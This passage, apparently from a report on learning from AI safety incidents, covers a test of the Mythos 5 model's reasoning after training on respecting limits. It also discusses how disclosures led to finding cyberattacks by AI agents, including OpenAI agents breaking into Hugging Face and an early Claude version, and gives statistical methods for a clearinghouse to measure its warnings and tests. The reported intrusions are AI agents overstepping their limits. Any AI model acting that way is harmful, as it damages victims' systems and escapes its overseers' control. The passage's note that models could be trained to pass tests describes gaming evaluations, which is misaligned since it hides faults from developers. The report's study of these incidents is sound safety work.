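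The same assessment includes a fairer test. Starting from the same half-trained model, researchers compared the released version of Mythos 5 with one that had received a wider range of the exercises about respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the released version averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning and the other version about 2.8. The test measured the effect of a specific remedy, but it was small and simulated, and it doesn't show that fewer people will be harmed.

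Disclosures can also prompt other companies to look for the same problem. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then encouraged other developers to conduct similar reviews. One company's disclosure led to the discovery of at least three earlier attacks that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Once an attack is found, the victims can change their passwords and the developer can close the route, although this doesn't undo the damage.

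### How a clearinghouse could measure its own value

A clearinghouse can't ethically withhold an urgent warning from half the hospitals to test its effect. But it could warn all 400 at once and choose 200 at random to receive a follow-up call to help them add the check. If those hospitals then had fewer double doses than the other 200, the call probably made the difference. This would measure the effect of the follow-up, but not of the warning itself.

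Staff should count errors in pharmacy records rather than in reports. A good warning makes people look harder for an error, so reports of it may rise even as it becomes rarer.

Injuries would usually be too rare to show a reliable difference. If the hospitals without a call had ten injuries and those with one had five, the difference might well be luck, since 15 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. If the counts were 100 and 50 near misses instead, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 10,000 trials. Near misses are therefore useful for evaluating a clearinghouse as well as for finding faults.

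Where random selection is impossible, the clearinghouse could compare the error it warned about with a similar one it didn't:

effect of warning = fall in the warned error − fall in the other error

Suppose double doses fall from 100 a month to 40 after a warning. Over the same months, another prescription error, which had no warning, falls from 100 to 70 because hospitals are updating their software. If double doses would have fallen at the same rate without the warning, then the warning prevented about 30 errors a month rather than 60.

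The clearinghouse could check whether its lessons help developers by turning each major incident into a test and running it on new models. If models from companies that received a lesson improved more than models from other companies, the lesson probably helped, although companies that sign up for lessons may also be more careful. Some versions of each test would have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.
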